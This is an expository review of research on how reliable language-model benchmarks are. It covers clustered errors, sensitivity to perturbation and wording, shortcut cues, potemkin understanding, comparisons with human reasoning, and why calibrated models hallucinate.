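The observed score is far above what independent errors would produce, so the errors must be concentrated in particular prompts or families. At 97% accuracy, a set of 16 answers contains 0.48 wrong answers on average. Only about 14% of the sets contain any errors, so those sets must contain about 3.4 on average, compared with about 1.2 if errors were independent. Family pass^4 covers all 16 answers. A reader who took it to cover only four would compare the observed 85.8% with the 89% expected from independent errors and wrongly conclude that the errors were almost independent.

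The observed figure is close to the second row, in which a model either always or never fails a given prompt. The average doesn't prove that this is the pattern, because a mixture of random slips and a few troublesome families would give a similar number. But it suggests that much of the unreliability comes from stable weaknesses. If so, asking the same question again would help less than the single-attempt score implies, and a developer who knew which questions were troublesome could route them elsewhere.

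Clustering is less reassuring when a model has to do many different things in a row. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy per step can still fail most long tasks. If every step is a new problem and the errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy has less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error.

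Kelly and colleagues also report a "Family Reliability Gap", the difference between the share of families a model solves at least once and the share it solves every time. The gap ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. They use it to separate a lack of ability from a failure to apply an ability consistently. However, nearly all the models solve close to 100% of families at least once, so the gap mostly reflects the share they solve every time. Models can also solve a family once by guessing. A model that picks at random among five plausible answers will be right at least once in four attempts 59% of the time. One success is therefore weak evidence of ability, especially when the answer is a small number, as in the question about steaming mugs.

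### Pictures cause most of the errors

Mistakes of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The total is high partly because 58% of the exam's prompts contain a picture. But a prompt with a picture still produced, on average, at least about twice as many wrong answers as one without.

Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that written reasoning starts from what the model has already extracted from the picture. If the model has miscounted six mugs as five, longer reasoning will usually still start from five. Extra reasoning is therefore more likely to help with the Monday cowboy riddle than with a misread picture.

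The exam therefore gives only limited evidence about how well models understand the world. Two families test cause and effect, and four test everyday physics, such as gravity or the continued existence of hidden objects. Another 21 test whether a model can carry out symbolic rules or follow restrictions on its answer. A model could also do badly because it processes visual input poorly, even if its knowledge of mugs and steam is sound.

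The human scores cast some doubt on the claim that the exam tests things people find easy. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If exactly four people answered each seed, all four must have been right on about 63% of the seeds, and one of them wrong on the other 37%. The best models scored higher, at around 97% on a single attempt, although their figure also covers the variations.

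The human figure doesn't show how often people would get all 16 answers in a family right. If their errors were independent, 90.8% accuracy would produce a perfect family only about 21% of the time, but human errors probably cluster too, so the real figure could be much higher. People are also inconsistent, as the next section discusses. The exam shows that the leading models are unreliable on easy questions, but not that they are less reliable than the people who answered them.

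### The scores are not everyday error rates

The exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions because the researchers kept a seed only if a model had failed it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate therefore doesn't show how often it gets easy questions wrong in ordinary use. If all five models on the selection panel had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly each time, the chance of at least one error in twenty answers would be 46%. For a question with a 99.9% chance of success, it would be 2%. The first kind of question is thus about 23 times as likely to enter the exam, although people may ask the second kind far more often.

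The filter let in some questions that a panel model had missed only by chance, and several of the tested models are newer than those in the panel. Both facts reduce the distortion, but estimating how often models make errors in everyday use would still require a sample of what people actually ask.

The selection of seed questions also exaggerates the contrast between models and people, because most raters had answered each final question correctly and at least one model had failed it. Despite this, the best models beat the raters' average on single attempts.

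Comparisons between companies also need care, because the panel had two Google models, two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, questions hard for Google's and Anthropic's models had more chances to enter the exam than questions hard only for OpenAI's. This could explain part of OpenAI's lead, though nobody has measured how much.

The exam is also fairly small. It has 136 families, so each is worth about 0.7 percentage points, and a score of 92.4% is uncertain by roughly 4 or 5 points in either direction. Kelly and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single prompts, which is right because the four prompts in a family are so alike. The uncertainty is too small to explain large differences, such as the one between 92.4% and 18.6%.

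### Predicting what a program will do

Computer programs allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can change a question and run the program to get the new answer. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) used CruxEval, a published set of short Python functions. The model reads a function and an input and has to predict the output. In an easy example, the function adds the letter "a" to whatever text it receives, so the input "x9j" gives "x9ja".

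The researchers altered the questions in two ways. For each of 684 programs, they created ten new inputs by making small changes to the original one. Separately, they kept the original inputs and rewrote the programs without changing their behavior. In one set of rewrites, they made changes such as swapping the two sides of a comparison, turning one kind of loop into another or inserting code that never runs. In another, they replaced variable names with common but irrelevant names from other programs.

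| Accuracy | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| New inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Programs with all ten new inputs right | 56.1% | 82.8% | 97.2% |
| Rewritten programs | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Renamed variables | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro look identical on the published questions but very different on the altered ones. The new inputs can't be much harder in general, because Gemini 3 Pro and the small GPT-5 Nano did about as well on them as on the originals. Eleven weaker open models, whose original accuracy ranged from 12% to 67%, also changed little. GPT-5.2's errors again clustered in certain programs. It got all ten inputs right for 56% of programs, compared with the roughly 10% expected if its errors had been independent from one input to the next.

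Surprisingly, GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, held up better than GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues hypothesise that Nano may be a compressed model and that compression may have made it less prone to overfitting, or fitting the training examples too closely to generalise. The difference could also come from how much reasoning each model did, since the researchers kept each company's default settings, which need not be equivalent.

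Another experiment changes how to interpret the 99%. Some inputs make a program stop with an error, for instance when it looks up the fifth item in a list of three. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error in only 15% of these cases, but the prompt had asked for an output value without mentioning errors. When the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 81%, GPT-5 Nano's from 72% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 49% to 98%. The original prompt had therefore caused most of the failures, and the low scores had greatly understated the models' ability.

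The researchers then extended the prompt to cover both errors and data types, and used it on the programs that ran normally. The change barely affected GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, almost the same as its 76.0% on the new inputs. GPT-5.2 now wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. The other losses remain unexplained.

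GPT-5.2 reached 99% only when the published program, input and prompt were used together. Changing any one of them lowered its score to between 76% and 80%. A model that had memorised the benchmark would behave this way, although direct evidence of memorisation would require access to its training data. Whatever the cause, a score near 78% is a better estimate than 99% of how well GPT-5.2, at those settings, predicts what an unfamiliar program of this kind will do. Gemini 3 Pro's published score was a fair guide to how well it does this.

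### Typos, extra symbols and paraphrases

If a model's score depends so much on the prompt, ordinary variations in how people write should matter too. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brittlebench* by altering the questions in popular benchmarks without changing the right answers. They added typing errors, spacing mistakes, meaningless symbols and irrelevant context such as an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the text. An automatic judge reviewed samples of every type of change, and three experts checked the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question still contained all the crucial information.

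The table gives the loss in percentage points for some of the models, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of changes, it uses the change that lowered the model's score most.

| Model | Typing and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
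| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors hurt every model, and the two commercial models did not clearly handle them better than a good open model. Padding hurt mainly the open models. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. The harm may have been small because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it turns awkward questions into the standard prose that models handle best. Questions reworded by people might be harder.

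These losses are the worst cases within each group, so they are larger than the average loss a user would see. GPT-5 was also running with very little reasoning. Many evaluators choose this setting to save money, but it understates what the model can do. Both commercial models came out in 2025, and newer ones may be more robust. The losses are still large enough to matter for leaderboards, where companies compete over a point or two. A single type of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

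Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They give each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of these numbers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The variance between questions is large when some questions are always easy and others always hard. The variance within questions is large when a model answers the same question correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each, and gets the first right every time and the second right in two wordings. The variance between questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within a question is 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the total variance.

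For some models in the study, wording accounted for up to half of the variance in whether answers were correct. This share shows how much a model's errors depend on phrasing, not how often it makes them, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. For example, a model might always get 99 of 100 questions right and get the last one right in half its wordings. It would be wrong only 0.5% of the time, but wording would account for half of its variance.

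It may also count some random variation as an effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version of a question only once, and a model might have answered the same wording differently on another run. They therefore treat their figure as an upper limit. Humanity's First Exam asks each question repeatedly, which Brittlebench does not, but it alters questions in far fewer ways.

### Right answers without the information

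All these tests assume that a system that understands a question will still answer correctly after the question is altered. But a system can also answer correctly without understanding the question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) demonstrated this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* by removing information that a reader needs and checking whether models still answered correctly.

They used natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The dog was not asleep" contradicts "The dog slept on the porch". With every noun deleted, the sentences become "The was not asleep" and "The slept on the". A person can no longer tell who slept or where, or whether both sentences are about the same animal. But "not" remains, and in some datasets negation is a strong sign of contradiction,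 because the people who wrote the contradictions often just negated something.

To compare models fairly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy after the change − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With three possible answers, chance accuracy is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 60% has an R of about 47, so it has kept nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

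On MNLI, a popular collection in which such cues are common, every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its advantage when all the nouns were removed. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, the same systems kept only 14% to 29%. Larger models weren't consistently different from smaller ones. The one model that reasoned before answering, Grok 4.7, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but this result rests on only 400 items per task.

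Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked in three ways whether memorisation explained the models' robustness, and found no link between exposure and robustness. Memorisation was plausible because MNLI is old and widely copied, so a model might recognise an item even with its nouns missing. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they could search for the sentences directly. The data contained the first sentence of 72% of the items in one part of ANLI, but of only 21% of those in MNLI. If exposure had made the models robust, they should have held up better on ANLI than on MNLI.

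Their best evidence comes from items that no model could have seen. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models outside the test write the second sentences. Some of these imitated MNLI, and others avoided its best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels, and 368 items remained, including some pairs taken from successive versions of the same article. When the researchers deleted nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. The advantage reversed when the researchers instead deleted small words such as "not", so the models had been relying at least partly on the cues.

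This doesn't rule out memorisation elsewhere, which remains a plausible explanation for GPT-5.2's results on the published programs. New or secret questions protect against memorisation, which is why Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts in its exam private, but they don't protect against cues. If all four prompts in a family share a hint that gives away the answer, a model can get all 16 answers right without using the skill the family is supposed to test.

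A model can still do well when words are missing from a question because it knows the subject, rather than because it has found a shortcut. Models also did well with words removed from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions without the cues found in MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that many of these questions could be answered from knowledge of biology alone.

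## Concepts that models can define but misapply, and how people compare

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that it is unsafe to assume a language model can apply a concept because it can define it. People usually make this assumption about each other. A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku as three lines of five, seven and five syllables usually assumes that the pupil could also recognise one. The paper's leading example is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, as in lines ending "stone", "light", "alone" and "night". GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when asked to write in it, chose words that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked about the result, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after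 Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

### Why a short exam works for people

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. It still works as a test of people's understanding because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will consistently get haikus wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

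Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let an interpretation f of a concept be a rule that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Call the correct interpretation f\*, and call the set of interpretations that people actually hold Fₕ. A keystone set S is a smallest set of examples for which

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, any misunderstanding that occurs in people leads to a wrong answer on at least one question in S. Models have their own set of possible interpretations, Fₗ. If Fₗ contains a wrong interpretation that agrees with f\* on every question in S, a model can answer them all correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

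The paper concludes that human exams are valid for models if Fₗ = Fₕ, but this condition is stricter than necessary. Models could misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, and an exam would still be valid as long as each of those misunderstandings led to a wrong answer somewhere in it. The practical question is whether models have misunderstandings that human exams fail to catch.

### Definitions, examples and edits

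The researchers tested for such misunderstandings with 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models first defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then did three tasks with the same concepts. In classification, they decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they wrote a new instance that met extra conditions. In editing, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

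The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the paper doubles the rate so that 1 means no better than chance. The table gives the error rates without this doubling. Its last column, which comes from a separate experiment, shows how often a model disagreed with itself about whether something it had written was an example of the concept.

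| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

These rates are high for systems that had just given correct definitions, but not every error shows a misunderstood concept. The generation prompts in game theory could require a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated number and an exact count of Pareto-optimal outcomes (where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A model may understand Pareto optimality and still fail to choose nine pairs of numbers that meet these requirements. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but only 17% of those in literature.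 Each model wrote just one instance per concept, so most of the differences between models in that column could be due to chance.

Some of the labels are debatable too, because whether a stranger's post shows a psychological bias is a matter of judgement. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority view of three psychologists to decide whether each post showed a bias such as naive cynicism. The models disagreed with the psychologists about 35% of the time. They were wrong only about 21% of the time on the game theory examples, which economics PhD students wrote and where concepts such as Nash equilibrium leave less room for judgement.

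### The missing human score

The study's biggest gap is that it did not test people on the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that anyone who understood the concepts would avoid such errors, and they print examples chosen to illustrate this. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to use what they learned. The post's author still doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the tasks, but this is also a guess.

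People, too, sometimes misapply rules they can state. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites earlier research by Lupyan in which people who could correctly explain how to tell odd from even often misclassified 798 as odd. Many who classified it correctly still called it "less even" than 400. A correct definition is therefore imperfect evidence of understanding in people as well, even for a concept that every schoolchild learns.

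Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they credited a model with passing the keystone only if it defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. This improved later performance only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a system with 90% accuracy and independent errors would do that only 35% of the time.

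The LessWrong post also complains that doubling the rates inflates them. A classification rate of 0.55 does sound worse than an error rate of 28%, but the paper explains the scaling, which is a reasonable way to allow for guessing. The post wrongly halves the generation and editing rates, which the paper had never doubled, and so reports both as 20% overall instead of 40%.

### Models that contradict themselves

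The last column of the table is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on an outside judge. Each model wrote five true and five false examples of every concept, and the researchers then asked it in a separate query whether each one was a true example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. Its verdict depends on whether it is writing the example or judging it, so it is hard to describe it as having one interpretation f, right or wrong.

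Some models rarely contradicted themselves. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did so 2% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, did so 1.5% of the time, though it took part only in the self-checking experiments. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, tied for the worst result.

A second automatic test covered a wider range of subjects. After a model answered a published exam question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. For example, Claude 3.5 answered a question about second cousins correctly and then made up a case in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins, which is correct because their great-grandfathers were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong.

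On average across nine models, the grade a model gave its own answer conflicted with the grade it should have given 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model makes the same mistake when answering and when grading. But some conflicts could be slips rather than misunderstandings, so the figure may not be a lower bound. The models also had to spot subtle errors that they had inserted on purpose, and they were told to reject an answer unless its reasoning was completely correct. On this test o3-mini's grades conflicted 33% of the time, over twenty times its rate on the other test. The measured amount of incoherence therefore depends heavily on the test used.

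### Newer models and stated rules

All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Later studies use different tasks, so their results don't update the table directly, but they show which parts of the problem have shrunk.

The strongest new models can apply a definition given in the prompt. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), each prompt gave a familiar word an unusual meaning, followed by a question that depended on that meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of 1,244 items, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%.

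Extensive knowledge can also make models miss errors. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to spot definitions that the researchers had damaged. One definition described a standby component as starting up when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both with reasoning switched on, accepted it. In 78 cases, both accepted a damaged definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. The study suggests that the stronger models filled in the missing words from what they already knew. Readers who know a subject well miss typing errors for much the same reason. The 78 cases were selected because the models disagreed, so they don't show that reasoning makes models worse at the task overall.

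The gap between stating and applying a concept also appears when models predict what people will do. A model might correctly say that a shopper can't know the crisps in a sealed packet are mouldy, then predict that she will put the packet back. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that models were 21 to 72 percentage points better at identifying what a character knew than at using it. A Llama model scored 99.4% on the first and 27.5% on the second. On a similar benchmark, OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and changes to the procedure recovered part of the lost accuracy. The gap varies too much between tests to be a fixed property of the models.

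In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a poker-playing agent stated a rule correctly and then didn't follow it. The agent wrote that it should raise if its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds (roughly, the chance of winning it needed to break even on a call) by more than 0.05. It put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The difference was 0.253, so under its own rule it should have raised. Instead, it called its hand one of "marginal strength" and didn't raise. Many human players would recognise the mistake.

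### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

One of the longest-running comparisons uses letter puzzles. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most such puzzles, and concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy.

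Critics suspected that the training text contained many similar puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, altered the puzzles to make them less familiar, as did Lewis and Mitchell (2024), on a larger scale, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave people and models invented alphabets. If *e* and *m* swap places, for instance, the letter after *l* is *e*, so the answer to the puzzle becomes *i j k e*. For other alphabets, they moved up to 20 letters or used symbols instead.

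On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabets became stranger. Harder puzzles combined an altered alphabet with other changes, such as reversing the order of the letters, and people struggled with these too. With three of these additional changes, people solved 26% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 20%. Lewis and Mitchell also altered a number puzzle, a three-by-three grid with one empty cell, by moving the empty cell from the bottom right corner or replacing the digits with symbols.

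| | Simple letter puzzles, all alphabets | Number grid, original | Empty cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 81% | 48% | 79% |

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replied to an earlier version of this criticism. To use a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to count badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it used them to look up the positions and did about as well as people. Nearly half of its remaining errors followed a different but valid rule, as did 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

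This is a good reply for the letter puzzles. People don't write programs to solve them, but someone with the alphabet on screen can run a finger along it, so giving the model a way to find positions makes the conditions more equal. The reply can't explain the results on the number grids, where moving the empty cell requires no extra counting. GPT-4 could also say where the empty cell was in all nine cases. A likelier cause is that GPT-4 had to answer at once, without reasoning in writing. A system that predicts what comes next is better suited to filling a gap at the end of a pattern than one in the middle.

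Some later models have overtaken people on the letter puzzles, and the scores now differ mostly from one model to another. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models a scrambled alphabet. In the harder condition, which requires moving two letters along instead of one, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scored 97.3% and GLM-5.3 scored 29.5%. People scored 51.5% in earlier research.

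### Plausibility in sentences and hierarchies

Two other lines of research test whether models use ordinary knowledge of what is likely to happen. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada's (2025) doctoral thesis, models rated how plausible an event was as its description became more general. A child is a person and a person is a living thing, so a system that finds it plausible for a child to like marmalade shouldn't find it implausible for a person and then plausible again for a living thing. Porada found that systems built on language models were inconsistent in this way. But the experiments first appeared in 2021 and used RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, so they are weak evidence about current models.

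*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) compared people and models more directly, using ambiguous Turkish sentences. One of them means "The bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong." Grammatically, either the bodyguard or the fashion model could have run away, but fashion models have more reason to flee reporters. In half of the 40 sentences with this structure, the description more plausibly applied to the person in the bodyguard's position. The 86 Turkish speakers chose that person 65.2% of the time when that reading was more plausible and 26.3% of the time when it was less plausible.

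The three models showed no such pattern. A Turkish version of GPT-2 chose that person 30% of the time in both conditions. A Turkish model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 50% to 60%. Qwen3-30B fell from 90% to 70%, the wrong direction.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Qwen3-30B uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for any one token. Qwen3 was also tested on only 20 of the sentences, too few to reliably detect even a shift as large as the one in people. The tasks differed too. People answered a question about who had run away, while Karakaş compared the probabilities that the models assigned to two continuations. Karakaş acknowledges these limits and confines the conclusions to the models tested. Finding out whether the difference persists would require asking people and a leading model the same question.

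### The case that people match patterns too

Studies like these often assume that a model that fails on an altered question is merely matching patterns, and that people reason from a structured model of the world. Studdiford and Lupyan tested the second assumption. They wrote 433 short prompts about everyday situations, each with a blank and two possible answers, and gave them to 46 language models and 142 people recruited online. In one prompt, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Another prompt replaces Chicago with a painting. The answer is "north" both times, because turning around doesn't move Ali or the other object.

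People averaged 71%, where guessing would give 50%. They were right about cardinal directions 64% of the time when the object was a city or another distant landmark, and 58% of the time when it was nearby. They judged the result of an action better when it had an effect (92% for changes of state) than when it had none (79%). In a follow-up experiment, coffee stood on a table while Ali turned on the stove, and 79% of people correctly said the coffee would get colder. When stew stood on the table instead, fewer than 1% said it would get colder.

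The models tended to do poorly on the same prompts. Gemma 4 12B best matched the human answers, and its accuracy across kinds of prompt had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, but it was only 61% accurate. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) were much more accurate than people, but their answers were less similar to people's because they avoided many human mistakes.

Careless clicking can't explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of 70 participants questions that people had missed, then asked the same questions again later in the session. Getting a question wrong once raised the odds of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84, and people wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

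But repeating an answer doesn't necessarily show a misunderstanding. Someone who reads that there is stew on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may reasonably suppose that Ali is about to heat the stew, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. That reader will give the same answer the second time and defend it. The researchers accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only which answer was more likely. If people's answers are reasonable for this reason, so are the same answers from models, and some of the failures in other tests of models may be reasonable for similar reasons.

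### What happens inside the models

To find out why the models' answers resembled people's, Studdiford and Lupyan studied the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each prompt, they wrote variants that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as "south" for "north", and variants that changed only incidental content, such as "mountain" for "painting". They then copied a head's activations from a variant into the model's run on the original prompt and measured how much the model's answer changed. They classed a head as abstract if it had a larger effect when the relation changed, and as content-sensitive if it had a larger effect when the incidental content changed.

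Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match between the model's answers and people's. Switching off the abstract heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The same pattern held across the 15 models analysed this way. The models contained abstract representations, but the resemblance between their answers and people's depended mainly on the content-sensitive ones. This fits the distinction from the taxi experiments between having a representation and using it.

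It is good evidence about these models but weaker evidence about people. Nobody can switch off parts of a participant's brain, so the claim that people and models share a mechanism rests on the similarity of their answers. Part of the result is also unsurprising, because human accuracy varied with the incidental content of the prompts, and the heads that track such content are the obvious place to look for the source of a match between people and models. The best-performing models, which people are most likely to rely on, couldn't be inspected in the same way.

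The behavioural finding doesn't depend on any of this, and it has a long history. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people can apply a logical rule in one setting and fail to apply it in another. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can reason abstractly. The person who places the painting to the south can step back and see the mistake. But they argue that people ordinarily rely on familiar patterns instead, and that this usually works because the right answer in everyday situations does depend on the details.

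### Differences that survive an equal test

Sensitivity to irrelevant detail is therefore a poor way to tell models from people. Both show it on the same everyday problems, and the strongest models are more accurate than people. The claim that people reliably apply what they can define also looks idealised. The potemkin rates may well be higher than people's would be, but without a human score we can't tell by how much.

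People were more robust than GPT-4 on altered puzzles. People and models had the same problems, and only the models' scores collapsed. The gap was partly due to a difference in tools, and it doesn't hold for the best models of 2026. As with the riddles and Humanity's First Exam, anyone claiming that people are more robust must now specify which model they mean.

The difference in the kinds of mistakes models and people make may last longer, and it is the one that matters for the argument about exams. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked people, o3, Claude and Gemini to state the rules behind puzzles made of coloured grids. Sometimes a rule fitted the examples but wasn't what the puzzle's designer intended. When models stated these unintended rules, they mentioned objects much less often than usual. People's unintended rules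 showed no such drop. This suggests that models find shortcuts in the grid that people don't, although counting words is an indirect way to measure this.

The close match that Studdiford and Lupyan found doesn't contradict this. Their prompts offered only two answers, so a person and a model could choose the same wrong one because of quite different misunderstandings. Their data show that the same questions are hard for both, but an exam designed for people is valid for models only if it also detects the misunderstandings particular to models. A fairer test would give the generation and editing tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly, and compare what people and models got wrong as well as how often.

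## Facts that appear once in the training data

The concepts in those tests appear many times in any large body of text, so a model that misapplies one has still been trained on examples of it. An obscure person's birthday may not appear at all, yet a pretrained model will usually supply one. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model must make such errors at a certain minimum rate if its probabilities match the text it learned from. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know".

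### What the training loss rewards

Pretraining adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss measures only how well the network predicts the text, so predicting a false date that appears in the text lowers the loss as much as predicting a true one. Kalai and colleagues add that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

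A network may have to continue the text "Mia Holdner was born on" when her birth date was not in its training data. If the date is a single token and the network spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, the loss is ln 365, about 5.9, whichever date comes next. If it instead keeps 90% of its probability for an admission of ignorance and spreads the other 10% evenly over the dates, the loss rises to ln 3,650, about 8.2. Admitting ignorance would lower the loss only if biographies often did so at that point. They rarely do, because people who write "was born on" nearly always know the date, so the network learns to give a date even when it has not learned the right one.

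A model that predicts text well can still produce false statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about what a named woman ate for lunch, where and on which day. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended. But if the same model writes whole sentences of this kind, choosing a plausible person, food and café, nearly all of them will be false.

Kalai and colleagues' proof uses only the probabilities of complete responses, so it would apply just as well to a system that produced a document all at once, if its developers had fitted it to the same text. They reject the explanation that models make these errors because they write one word at a time and, having written "was born on", have to finish the sentence somehow. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and people also speak one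 word at a time.

### The "is it valid?" task

The proof compares writing a response with the simpler task of judging whether one is valid. It divides a finite set of plausible responses into valid responses, V, and errors, E, and assumes that the source of the training text contains only valid ones. In the judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid (IIV), half the items come from that source and half are picked from E with equal probability. The task is to tell which items are valid.

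Any language model can serve as a judge in this test, because it assigns a probability to every response. The rule is to label a response valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this rule gets wrong, and let err be the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Then

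err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Even if "I don't know" counts as a second valid response, the ratio is only 2/364, about 0.5%.

The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration. For the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between how often the model writes one of them and how often one appears in the source of the training text.

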